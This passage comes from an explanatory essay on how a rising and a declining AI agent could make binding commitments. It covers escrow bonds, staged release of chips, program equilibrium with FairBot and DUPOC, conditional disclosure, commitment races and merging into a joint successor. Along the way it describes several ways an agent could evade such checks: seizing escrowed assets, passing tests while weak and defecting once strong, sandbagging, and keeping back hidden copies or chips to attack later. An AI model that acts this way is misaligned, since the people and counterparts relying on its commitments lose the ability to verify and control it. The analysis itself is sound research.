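A better source for the bond might be the growth itself. If R's rise depends on new chips, the supplier could deliver them straight to the third party, so that the bond grew as R did. Patell and Guest suggest that deposits might increase with the American economy, because a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country that AI had made rich. They also mention depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant. Similarly, if the disputed resource yielded ten times as much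 after R's rise, R's bond would have to be more than ten times as large.

D cannot safely hold the bond itself, because it could keep the 2.2 and fight anyway, for a total of 8.5. Even with a neutral holder, D would have a reason to provoke or invent a breach if it stood to receive the forfeited assets. Destroying the assets instead would remove that incentive, but R would then have to trust the holder not to destroy them over a false alarm.

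The holder must also keep the bond out of R's reach after R has become more powerful. Patell and Guest warn that a country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. As a partial remedy, the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the other party, so the attacker would have to defeat both at once.

AI agents can use escrow more easily than states, which have no reliable authority above them. A bank, a court or a cloud company could hold an agent's deposit as long as the agent was much weaker than the institution. Software could also release the assets when given proof that R had met the conditions. Both arrangements become doubtful if R can eventually overpower the institution or break into the software.

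### Letting R rise in stages

A third party could also hold the chips that will make R stronger and release them in batches, one per round, while R pays D. With five equal batches, R's chance of winning rises by 0.08 with each one. D can collect the whole yield for five rounds, worth 4.10 today, and at most 37% of it afterwards, worth another 2.18. The total of 6.28 is slightly less than the 6.3 D can get by fighting, so D fights.

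Six batches are enough to keep D from fighting, as in the earlier example of six equal steps. D gets a total of 6.63 and R gets at least 3.37, so both do better than if they fought at the start.

The extra time is what prevents war. Chadefaux shows that bargaining more often does not prevent it if power shifts just as fast as before. If R and D divided the first round into six short ones, R could still pay D only one round's yield before R's chance reached 0.7.

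The schedule could also fail before the transfer is complete. After three of the six batches, R already has an even chance of beating D, and it may be strong enough to seize the remaining chips or buy more elsewhere. Equal batches may not increase R's strength equally. If the fourth batch let R train a much better model, most of the shift in power would come in that round, and D might prefer to fight before it.

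### The last step of an exchange

A different problem arises when each agent has something to hand to the other. Suppose they want to exchange assets worth 2 units each. If R sends everything first, D can keep both sets. If they trade in 20 instalments, whoever goes first risks only 0.1 at a time. But the agent due to send the last instalment has already received everything, so it has no reason to send it. If the other agent foresees this, it will hold back its own last instalment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier instalment, back to the first.

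This unravelling depends on both agents knowing which step is the last and having nothing to lose after it. If they expect to keep trading, and cheating would end that trade, future gains of more than 0.1 make the last step safe. A threat of war would be less convincing, because D would lose more in a war than the 0.1 it was fighting over. The six-batch plan also avoids the problem, because after the last batch neither agent owes the other anything, and the split of 63% and 37% gives each at least what it could get by force.

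Cryptographers have studied a strict version of this problem called fair exchange. Two parties want to swap digital items, such as signatures on a contract, so that either both get what they want or neither does. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that no protocol can guarantee this without a trusted third party. Roughly speaking, messages arrive one at a time, so at some point one party can obtain its item while the other still can't, and the first party can then stop sending messages.

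Two approaches come close. In gradual release, the parties reveal their secrets a bit at a time, so if one stops, both have about the same amount left to guess. The simplest versions assume that the parties have similar computing power. If R can make guesses a thousand times as fast as D, it can search about ten more bits in the same time, so it can stop early and work out the rest alone. In optimistic fair exchange, a third party steps in only if something goes wrong, but both sides must still be able to reach it and trust it after R has grown more powerful.

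The impossibility result applies to guaranteed fairness. R and D can do without a guarantee if each would lose more by stopping early than it could gain.

### Automatic penalties and permanent guarantees

If the agents cannot agree on who should hold a bond, a machine might hold it instead. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. When there is credible evidence that a state has launched a first strike, the mechanism locks or destroys some of that state's important assets. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres.

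No human holder then needs the courage to impose the penalty, but the machine has to detect attacks. D could fake the evidence to cripple R, and R could try to conceal a real attack. An override would protect R against false alarms, but a much stronger R might use it to escape the penalty. R could also build new systems outside the mechanism. Patell and Guest suggest, more speculatively, that the mechanism could treat this as a breach too.

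They call a measure a "foreclosure guarantee" if it makes the feared action extremely difficult or impossible. A developer might guarantee that its AI systems lack certain dangerous abilities, or will refuse to use them even when their operator asks. If this worked, it would do for D what a permanent cap on R's strength does in the running example.

Patell and Guest see serious obstacles. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo its training to refuse. Rivals would have to check the systems they know about and make sure no secret ones exist. Even a harmless AI system might do research that led to a dangerous weapon.

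An AI system that carries the guarantee might also help to build a successor without it. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to work on the next unless it carried the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that this would be risky even if it were possible, because developers need to be able to correct a system's goals, and the same technique could make bad principles permanent.

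### When the promiser can change

They describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that would restrain a state today may be too small once AI has made it far stronger. A large sacrifice made as a gesture of goodwill does not help, because a state that plans to exploit its future advantage has at least as much reason to make it as a peaceful one. Both want to avoid an attack while they are still vulnerable. In their formal model, a forfeitable deposit works if it is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from breaking its word, which is how the 2.2 above was calculated for R.

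In the type shift problem, the promiser's aims change. A new government may be more aggressive, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as their power grows. Chadefaux warns that a new leader might abandon an agreed schedule of arms reductions. Patell and Guest show that the other side will refrain from fighting only if the chance of such a change is no greater than what it would lose by fighting now divided by what it would lose by being exploited later. Under the 35/65 split, a chance of about 6% that R would turn aggressive is enough to make D fight.

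Patell and Guest write about states, and some of their proposals, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force, have no obvious counterpart for AI agents. The power shift problem applies directly to AI agents. The type shift problem may be worse for them, because a developer can retrain or replace an agent at any time, which could change its goals faster and more completely than an election changes a government's.

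Retraining could also make a bond ineffective. If R's developer trained it to stop caring about the chips or money in escrow, R would not mind forfeiting them. The bond would be safer if the developer, or whoever else could retrain R, also lost something when R forfeited it.

A developer can freeze a model's weights, whereas nobody can keep a government exactly as it is. Freezing R's weights would prevent retraining from changing its goals, though R might still behave differently in a new situation. D would have to confirm that R was running the frozen weights and that the developer was not training a replacement. R could also gain power without any change to its weights by running more copies of itself on more chips.

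## Commitments other agents can read in source code

A bond penalizes R for breaking its promise. If D could read the code that determines R's behaviour, R might instead be able to show in advance that it will keep the promise. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied how players would behave if they could read each other's decision procedures. Their standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

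In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

### Programs that recognise their own copies

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two copies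 form a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when the others do all they can to hold it down. The players can pick any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least its threat point. They then all submit the same program, which plays each player's part in that outcome against copies of itself and holds anyone who submits a different program to their threat point.

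For R and D, the result depends on when they choose their programs. If they choose before R's rise, D can threaten to fight immediately, which would leave R with 2.7. The 35/65 split gives both agents more than that fight would, so a pair of programs can sustain it. If they choose after the rise, R can secure 6.3 by force, and no program equilibrium gives it less. To sustain the split, R's program must therefore be in place before R becomes strong and stay in place afterwards.

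Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs would defect if one contained a stray comment, or if one were written in Python and the other in C++. Each player could list other programs that it accepts, but would have to think of every suitable partner beforehand.

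### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it, so it can't be exploited.

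Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see because each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on finding a proof about the first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and academics were given a version of this problem, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

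The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would have its proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The system can prove this from their source code. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and the FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

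Critch and colleagues explain that the theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has a proof.
2. S says that both programs cooperate if S has a proof. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that both cooperate.
3. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.
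4. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S says, which means that steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems. This would solve the problem of the last instalment in an exchange, because each agent could submit a program that sends its last instalment if it can prove that the other's program will do the same.

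FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against any program that always cooperates.

### Limits on the search

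A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough, but otherwise they miss the proof and defect.

Critch and colleagues call this limited program DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). When two CUPODs with large limits meet, Löb's theorem yields a proof that both will defect, so they do, even though CUPOD looks friendlier because it cooperates by default. With a limit of only ten characters, CUPOD cannot even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

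The limit also gives agents a reason to write clear code. A program gets no cooperation from DUPOC if its code is too complicated to analyse within k characters, even if it would have cooperated. Trying every string in alphabetical order would take far too long, but DUPOC could start with a proof someone already worked out. R could keep its program short and give D the proof with it.

Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, though two programs that always did this would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it, then copies that response. If the probability is 5%, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one cooperates outright, and every level above it copies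 that choice. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

### Demanding proof and giving the benefit of the doubt

In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DUPOC meets CUPOD (they call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot) and both have the same search limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this for large limits but could not prove it.

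The proof uses the symmetry between the two programs. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

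Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long. Well over half of it deals with the first of the five steps above. Earlier researchers had assumed that a system can check a proof using a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser limit, which lets the second proof's length grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the first's, and showed that Löb's argument still works.

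The outcome is known for 69 of the 78 pairings in a set of twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question in logic. A program may cooperate only because its search found no reason to defect. To rely on this, the other program has to prove that the search will find no such reason, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the same limit as the search.

Being able to read code does not guarantee cooperation. When Duclaux and colleagues let players choose among eight programs, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating alone. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gave DupocBot some weight. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher scores became more common, and all of them ended in full cooperation.

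### When programs see only part of each other

Rivals may be unwilling to show each other all of their code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to programs it would cooperate with, and more cautious programs require a higher probability. They measure transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the information removes.

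Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 0.5 needed a transparency of 0.14 to cooperate if the information was about behaviour, and 0.07 if it was about the code's text. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

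These thresholds come from one small set of programs with one set of payoffs, on the assumption that the undecided searches fail. If those searches succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other side sees, the equilibria are the same as in the original game, leaving aside randomised choices. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. They give the example of a player who tests the other's program on a set of inputs but never reads it. The program can behave well on those inputs and differently on all others. If D tests R while R is weak, R can pass every test and still break the deal once it is strong, unless D can make a test look exactly like the real situation after R's rise.

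### A program for R

To promise D 65% of the yield in every later round, R could submit a program as short as this:

```
In every round:
    if D has attacked, fight
    otherwise, take 35% of the yield and leave D 65%
```

D could submit a program that runs once, before the first round:

```
If there is a proof of at most k characters that R's program
leaves D 65% in every round unless D attacks:
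    keep the peace
otherwise:
    fight now
```

R gets 3.5 if it submits this program and 2.7 if it submits one that fails D's check. D gets 6.5 by keeping the peace and 6.3 by fighting, so neither gains by submitting something else. D can find the proof easily and without Löb's theorem, because R's program reacts to what D has done instead of predicting it.

But the proof is about the program, and D needs to know what R will do. Once R has risen, it would gain by breaking the deal, so it has a reason to look for anything the program leaves out.

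R might replace the program after D inspects it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of program commitments. If R can install new code in the second round, D has learned only what R will do in the first, and R gains at least 2.8 by making the change. A line forbidding changes would not help, because R could delete it. Hardware or a third party has to keep the program in place and, like the holder of a bond, must be able to withstand R once R is strong.

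R might also leave the program unchanged and act through another agent. It could run a modified copy of itself or help its developer train a successor, and either could demand 63% while the original kept offering D its 65%. To prevent this, R's program would have to stop R from building, running or giving resources to any agent that was not bound by the same promise. It would also have to bind the developer, or at least whoever controlled the chips.

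Requiring every successor to be an exact copy would rule out improvements. A proof-based rule allows them, since it accepts any successor that provably keeps the deal and passes the rule on. However, a successor that plans for itself might decide what to do by searching for proofs, and R would then have to trust those proofs. This is difficult because, by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if this has a proof, it is true" for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. R therefore cannot use a proof system to prove in general that it can trust a successor that relies on the same system. The two-line program avoids this problem because it pays D without having to prove anything first.

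The program may also fail to cover resources that R acquires later. Suppose it controls R's present chips but not the new ones R then buys. R would still keep the 35/65 split as long as the new chips alone gave it no more than about a 39% chance of winning by force, the same limit as for a handover of capability. The program therefore has to control enough of R's resources that the rest would not put R above this limit.

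D needs to be about 94% sure that R will keep the deal. If the deal depends on three separate conditions (that the program stays in place, that it covers copies and successors, and that it controls enough of R's later resources), D has to be about 98% sure of each.

Another obstacle is that today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of learned numbers, not two-line programs. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between such networks and the programs in their proofs. R could get around this by giving a short program control of its chips and payments. D would then not have to prove anything about the network, but would still need evidence that the hardware was running that program.

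### Showing code without showing weaknesses

R may have good reasons not to let D read its code, since D might learn how to attack R or copy its methods. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The second country may therefore refuse inspection even if its army is strong, and if the first thinks that army is probably weak, the two go to war.

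Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals its private information only if the other side's device commits to an agreed response. In the example, the strong country would admit the inspectors only if the first country's device ruled out attacking the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure without an agreement. Devices that disclose unconditionally support fewer outcomes, because a side that has revealed its secrets would struggle to punish cheating.

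This could help with sandbagging, because R could open its internal workings only to a version of D that provably used the access only to measure R's strength. The model assumes that whatever a side discloses is true. D's commitment would also have to last, because R could not take the information back if someone later changed D's program.

### Demands locked in too early

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. D would not normally destroy the whole resource to punish R for refusing a demand, because D would lose more than R. But if R could see in D's source code that D would do it anyway, R's fallback would drop from 2.7 to zero, and R would have to accept almost any terms. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a forum post, notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

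Two agents may also commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If commitments take time to verify, both may commit to 60% before either sees the other's commitment.

In the running example, suppose R's program binds it permanently, so that the only question is where R's share falls between 27% and 37%. If R first commits to fight unless it gets 36%, D does best to accept 64%. If D first commits to fight unless it gets 72%, R does best to accept 28%. If each makes its commitment before seeing the other's demand, the demands add up to 108% and R and D fight.

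Both may still have reason to hurry, a situation called a commitment race. Suppose R expects to end up with 28%, worth 2.8, if it waits. If it commits to 36%, it gets 3.6 if D has not yet committed and 2.7 if D has. Committing is better for R if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that D has not committed. The same figure applies to D. Even if each is 85% sure that the other has already committed, each still expects to do better by committing.

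Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to reach agreement, because they choose their programs before they see each other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. One employer gets 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, the other gets 1 and 3, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If the assistants do not agree on a slot, both employers get nothing. This happens if each assistant expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, and so submits a program that always insists on its own employer's favourite slot.

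Agents could avoid incompatible commitments by each making a demand that it withdraws if the other has made a conflicting one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent that sees such a clause can exploit it by demanding more. Each agent may therefore prefer a demand it cannot withdraw.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different kind of conditional commitment, the safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the agents bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, and sometimes leaves them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents keep their original demands and agree only on a less destructive way to resolve conflicts, so they do not have to agree on a fair split.

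R and D, for example, could agree to settle clashing demands by a lottery with the same odds as the war. With a 0.3 chance of winning the whole resource, R would expect 3 instead of the 2.7 it would expect from war, and D would expect 7 instead of 6.3. Powell observed that states have no way to make the loser accept the result. Programs might be able to, but they would have to bind R very firmly, because if D won, R would get nothing by honouring the result and could expect 6.3 by fighting after its rise.

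DiGiovanni and colleagues apply this idea in what they call renegotiation programs. Each contains an ordinary program, which sets its demands, and a rule for improving on a bad outcome. When two renegotiation programs meet, they compute what their ordinary programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both rules give the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their ordinary programs. With such programs, the two assistants could fall back on the third time slot whenever they insisted on different slots.

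However, a less harmful fallback can lead an agent to demand more. R would accept 28% if the alternative were war, but not if it were a lottery worth 3. D will therefore want R's demands to stay the same whether or not D agrees to the lottery. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this participation independence. It is also considering a stricter test, which requires R's demands to be the same as if R had known from the start that D would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whatever the other agent does, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no lottery, passes the first test and fails the second.

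DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. They assume that players are certain others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that players choose to renegotiate when their options are equally good. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least, so the two assistants would each get at least 1.

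That guarantee is worth little to R and D. Any division of the resource is efficient, including one that gives everything to the other side, so the guaranteed minimum for each is zero, which is less than either gets from war. The result protects agents from conflicts that are worse for both than complete surrender, such as mutual annihilation, but it does not rule out the war in the running example.

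Surrogate goals are a safe Pareto improvement meant to reduce the harm from threats. Suppose D might threaten to destroy R's chips. R could build a successor that cares slightly more about some worthless file than about the chips. D would then do better to threaten the file, and if it carried out the threat, nothing of value would be lost. This works only if the successor gives in to threats against the file as often as R would have given in to threats against the chips. If it gave in less often, D would go back to threatening the chips.

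Agents may still insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem. The 2024 proofs also assume that agents commit at the same time and can read exactly how each other's programs would respond to any alternative. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that unpublished work suggests simultaneous commitment may not be essential. It also says that one of the published programs needs revision because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which other agents could exploit.

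### Bargaining before the programs are fixed

Program equilibrium assumes that each program is the best reply to the other, so it does not explain how agents that cannot yet see each other's programs would arrive at such programs. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not assume that agents reach an equilibrium. In its model, agents' beliefs about each other may be wrong, and they may lock in incompatible demands even when both would prefer a deal.

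The model divides time at a date T, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs specify their demands and what they will do if the demands clash. Before T, an agent can commit to limits on its future program, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

D might close the channel through which it sees R's early demands, because R has less reason to rush a demand that cannot influence D. D could reopen the channel once it was able to commit to a more sophisticated program. The danger is that R might close its own channel for the same reason, leaving both to commit without seeing what the other is doing.

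DiGiovanni keeps two demanding assumptions, that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information of the kind Fearon describes. But the model allows abilities to change over time, which matters for R because the ability to write and verify a complete program might arrive only after R's rise, too late to reassure D.

R could make a simpler commitment before then. It might give D all of the first round's yield and bind itself never to take more than 41% of any later round, the highest cap D would accept. The agents could settle the exact split later. A cap is easier to write than a full bargaining program, but it too must bind R's successors and enough of R's later resources.

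## Building a joint successor and handing resources to it

The two agents could merge by designing a joint successor, a new agent that pursues a mixture of their goals, then giving it everything they own and shutting down. R would no longer exist as a separate agent, so there would be no need for a program that binds R as it grows and covers everything it later builds or buys.

An early version of the idea appears in *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing list post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. They can avoid some of these problems by merging, but a merged company has to monitor managers and staff who have aims of their own, and this leads to losses that economists call agency costs.

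Dai argued that AIs could merge by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. This would avoid lasting agency costs, because the third AI would have only the agreed aims and the originals would need to check it only once, while building it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

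Some minds might be able to rewrite themselves but not merge. Dai suggested that a group of them could all adopt the same combined goals, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. Groups might stop combining this way once only two remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

### Proving code by rebuilding

Tim Freeman proposed a method that needs no third party. If agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs a program S, it can show B a copy of S, but B cannot tell whether A's hardware is running it. In Freeman's method, A and B jointly build a new machine, A′, and both watch to make sure that it will run S. A then gives A′ all of its resources and shuts down, so B never has to find out what A was running.

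In 2009 Dai pointed out that a small change would turn Freeman's method into a merger. A and B first agree on the program for A′, and once A′ is ready, both agents hand their resources to it and shut down. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction". His observation weakened one of his arguments from the year before, that checking a merger would be much easier than proving source code. If Freeman's method works, merging and proving source code require the same kind of supervised building.

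Scott Alexander calls such a deal a value handshake in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, about five years after writing it. One character imagines two superintelligent AIs in distant star systems, neither of which knows whether the other came first and is already far stronger. If both adopt the average of their goals, each swaps a 50% risk of losing everything for a near-certainty of getting part of what it wants.

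A reader objected that some agents would not want this insurance. An AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips to a guaranteed half. R and D also value every unit equally, so their only reason to merge is that a fight would destroy a tenth of the resource.

Alexander gives a fuller example in *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. Both know the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could replace themselves with a single AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. They would then avoid the need to arm, the risk that a third party attacks a weakened winner, and any damage the loser might do before its defeat.

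A treaty that divided the universe would avoid the same losses, but Alexander thinks a merger would be better because the merged AI could put each resource to its most productive use. Suppose one region can produce 10 units of paperclips or 5 of thumbtacks, and another can produce 5 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If the AIs split each region in half and don't trade, they make 7.5 units of each product. A merged AI could make 10 of each.

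### Why nobody would be left to break the deal

In Alexander's example the odds stay at 60–40, but here R's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, so the merger has to come before the rise. If R and D merged today and weighted their goals by today's odds, 30% of the yield would go to R's goals and 70% to D's. This is worth 3 to R and 7 to D, more than either would get by fighting. If they waited until after the rise, the same rule would give D only 30%. D would then do better by fighting before the rise, because even if it took all of the first round's yield, its total from waiting would be 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

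After the merger, the new chips and better training methods that would have strengthened R strengthen the successor instead, and no separate R exists to use them against D. If R had only promised to keep the 35/65 split, it would gain at least 2.8 by breaking that promise from the second round on, but nobody can collect that gain once R has handed everything over and shut down.

The successor should have no reason to change the split either. It would judge any change by its current goals, and dropping D's part would be a loss under them. This assumes that R and D gave it the goals they intended. Choosing the goal weights is a separate problem, so suppose for now that the successor spends 35% of the yield on R's goals and 65% on D's.

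### The fallback clause

Participants in later forum discussions described the merger as a procedure with four steps:

1. The agents bargain over the design of the successor.
2. They build it at a site that both can observe.
3. They transfer their resources to it, perhaps gradually.
4. They shut down.

Cheating is easiest in the third step. If R transfers its chips first, D might keep its own and attack. A critic of the 2009 proposal compared the difficulty to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

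Dai's solution was to write a fallback into the successor's program. If only one agent transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have acted. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer.

In the running example, D would fight now without a merger. So if D transfers its resources and R does not, the successor fights R with D's resources and at D's present odds. The table gives R's payoff first and D's second.

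| | D transfers | D withholds |
|---|---|---|
| R transfers | 3.5, 6.5 | 2.7, 6.3 |
| R withholds | 2.7, 6.3 | 2.7, 6.3 |

Neither agent can lose by transferring, and each gains if the other transfers too. With these numbers, the clause removes the incentive to cheat, but the numbers depend on several conditions.

The successor has to be built quickly, because the clause protects D only while D's own alternative is good. Suppose the building work runs into the second round, and R and D split the first round's yield 35/65 in the meantime. By then R can get 6.3 by force, so stalling is worth at least 0.35 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.02 to R, compared with 3.5 from merging on time. R would therefore have an incentive to delay by objecting to the blueprints. D would need to set a deadline in the first round and fight if R missed it.

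The clause also has to restore what each agent had before, which may be difficult. If R moves all its chips to the shared site and D then withholds its own resources, the successor will behave as R would have. But D helped to build the site and knows where R's chips are, so R's chance of winning may have fallen below 0.3. Transferring in small batches would limit this risk. The same critic answered that each batch would still be at risk, and that a method without this risk would work just as well for a single transfer. The critic added that some assets, such as privileges granted by outsiders, cannot be divided.

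Finally, the successor needs to know how each agent would have acted, so each has to supply its decision procedure for the other to inspect. An agent could supply a more aggressive procedure than the one it actually uses, which brings back the danger that agents will commit to threats too early.

### The merge game

Dai conjectured that agents can reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's source code. Other participants in the 2009 discussion tested this by defining two games and comparing what players could achieve in each.

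The merge game and the source-swapping game both start from an ordinary two-player game G. In the merge game, each player submits a fallback strategy for itself and a joint plan, which specifies what both players will do and may include a lottery. If the two joint plans are identical, a machine carries out the plan; otherwise, each player uses its fallback. The source-swapping game is the program game from the previous section, played on G, and every program in it must eventually reach a decision.

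A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does, if it can randomize its moves. By the minimax theorem, this equals the player's threat point. In both games, the enforceable outcomes are exactly those that give each player at least its security level.

Neither game can enforce an outcome that gives a player less than its security level, because a player who expected such an outcome could switch to its safest strategy. In the merge game, it would submit a joint plan that the other player had not chosen, with its safest strategy as the fallback. In the source-swapping game, it would submit a program that plays that strategy regardless of the other program.

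In the merge game, suppose both players submit the same plan for an outcome that gives each at least its security level, and each chooses the fallback that most limits the other's payoff. A player who submits a different plan triggers the other's fallback and gets no more than its own security level, so it cannot gain. Changing only the fallback has no effect, because the plans still match.

In the source-swapping game, both players submit Tennenholtz's program, which follows the plan against copies of itself and punishes anything else.

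If the plan includes a lottery, the two programs also need a shared source of randomness. Each player can attach a randomly chosen 0 or 1 to its program. Both programs then add the two numbers and treat an even total as heads and an odd total as tails. As long as one player chooses at random, the other cannot change the odds. Dai noticed that this fails if one player reveals its number first, because the other can then choose the outcome. The players would have to swap programs simultaneously or use cryptography to seal their numbers before revealing them.

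In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets at least 1, and the other player can limit that player to 1 by also defecting. Each player's security level is therefore 1.

| Joint plan | First player gets | Second player gets | Can the games enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Only the first player defects | 3 | 0 | No |
| A coin toss: on heads both cooperate, on tails only the first defects | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |

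Both players can enforce mutual cooperation in the merge game by submitting the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". If either player submits anything else, the other defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

Dai added a step in which the players decide, after building the machine, whether to transfer their resources to it. The result stays the same because the players can program the machine to carry out the fallbacks if anyone withholds their resources.

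The coin toss in the last row gives nearly all the benefit of cooperating to one player, and the games enforce it just as well as an equal split. Dai wanted to replace the courts that enforce agreements, and he left bargaining over the terms of those agreements as a separate problem. R and D would still have to agree on a share for R between 27% and 37%.

Some participants asked why the result counts as one agent, when it could equally be two agents running code they had agreed on. Dai replied that machines running the same decision procedure can count as one machine spread over several places. He preferred to think of a single central machine because a scattered one also has to tell its own parts from impostors and keep them in agreement.

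The proof assumes that G includes every player and every move. This is a strong assumption because R may have a hidden copy of itself.

### Assets and copies that R keeps back

Suppose R hands over most of its chips but secretly keeps enough to attack the successor later. How strong would the hidden part have to be?

If the successor kept serving R's goals even after R attacked, R would risk very little by attacking. The resource would be worth 9 after a fight. R would get all of it by winning and 35% of it, or 3.15, by losing, so attacking would beat the 3.5 from peace if the hidden part had more than about a 6% chance of winning. If the successor instead stopped serving R's goals after an attack, R would get nothing by losing, and attacking would beat peace only if the hidden part had more than about a 39% chance of winning.

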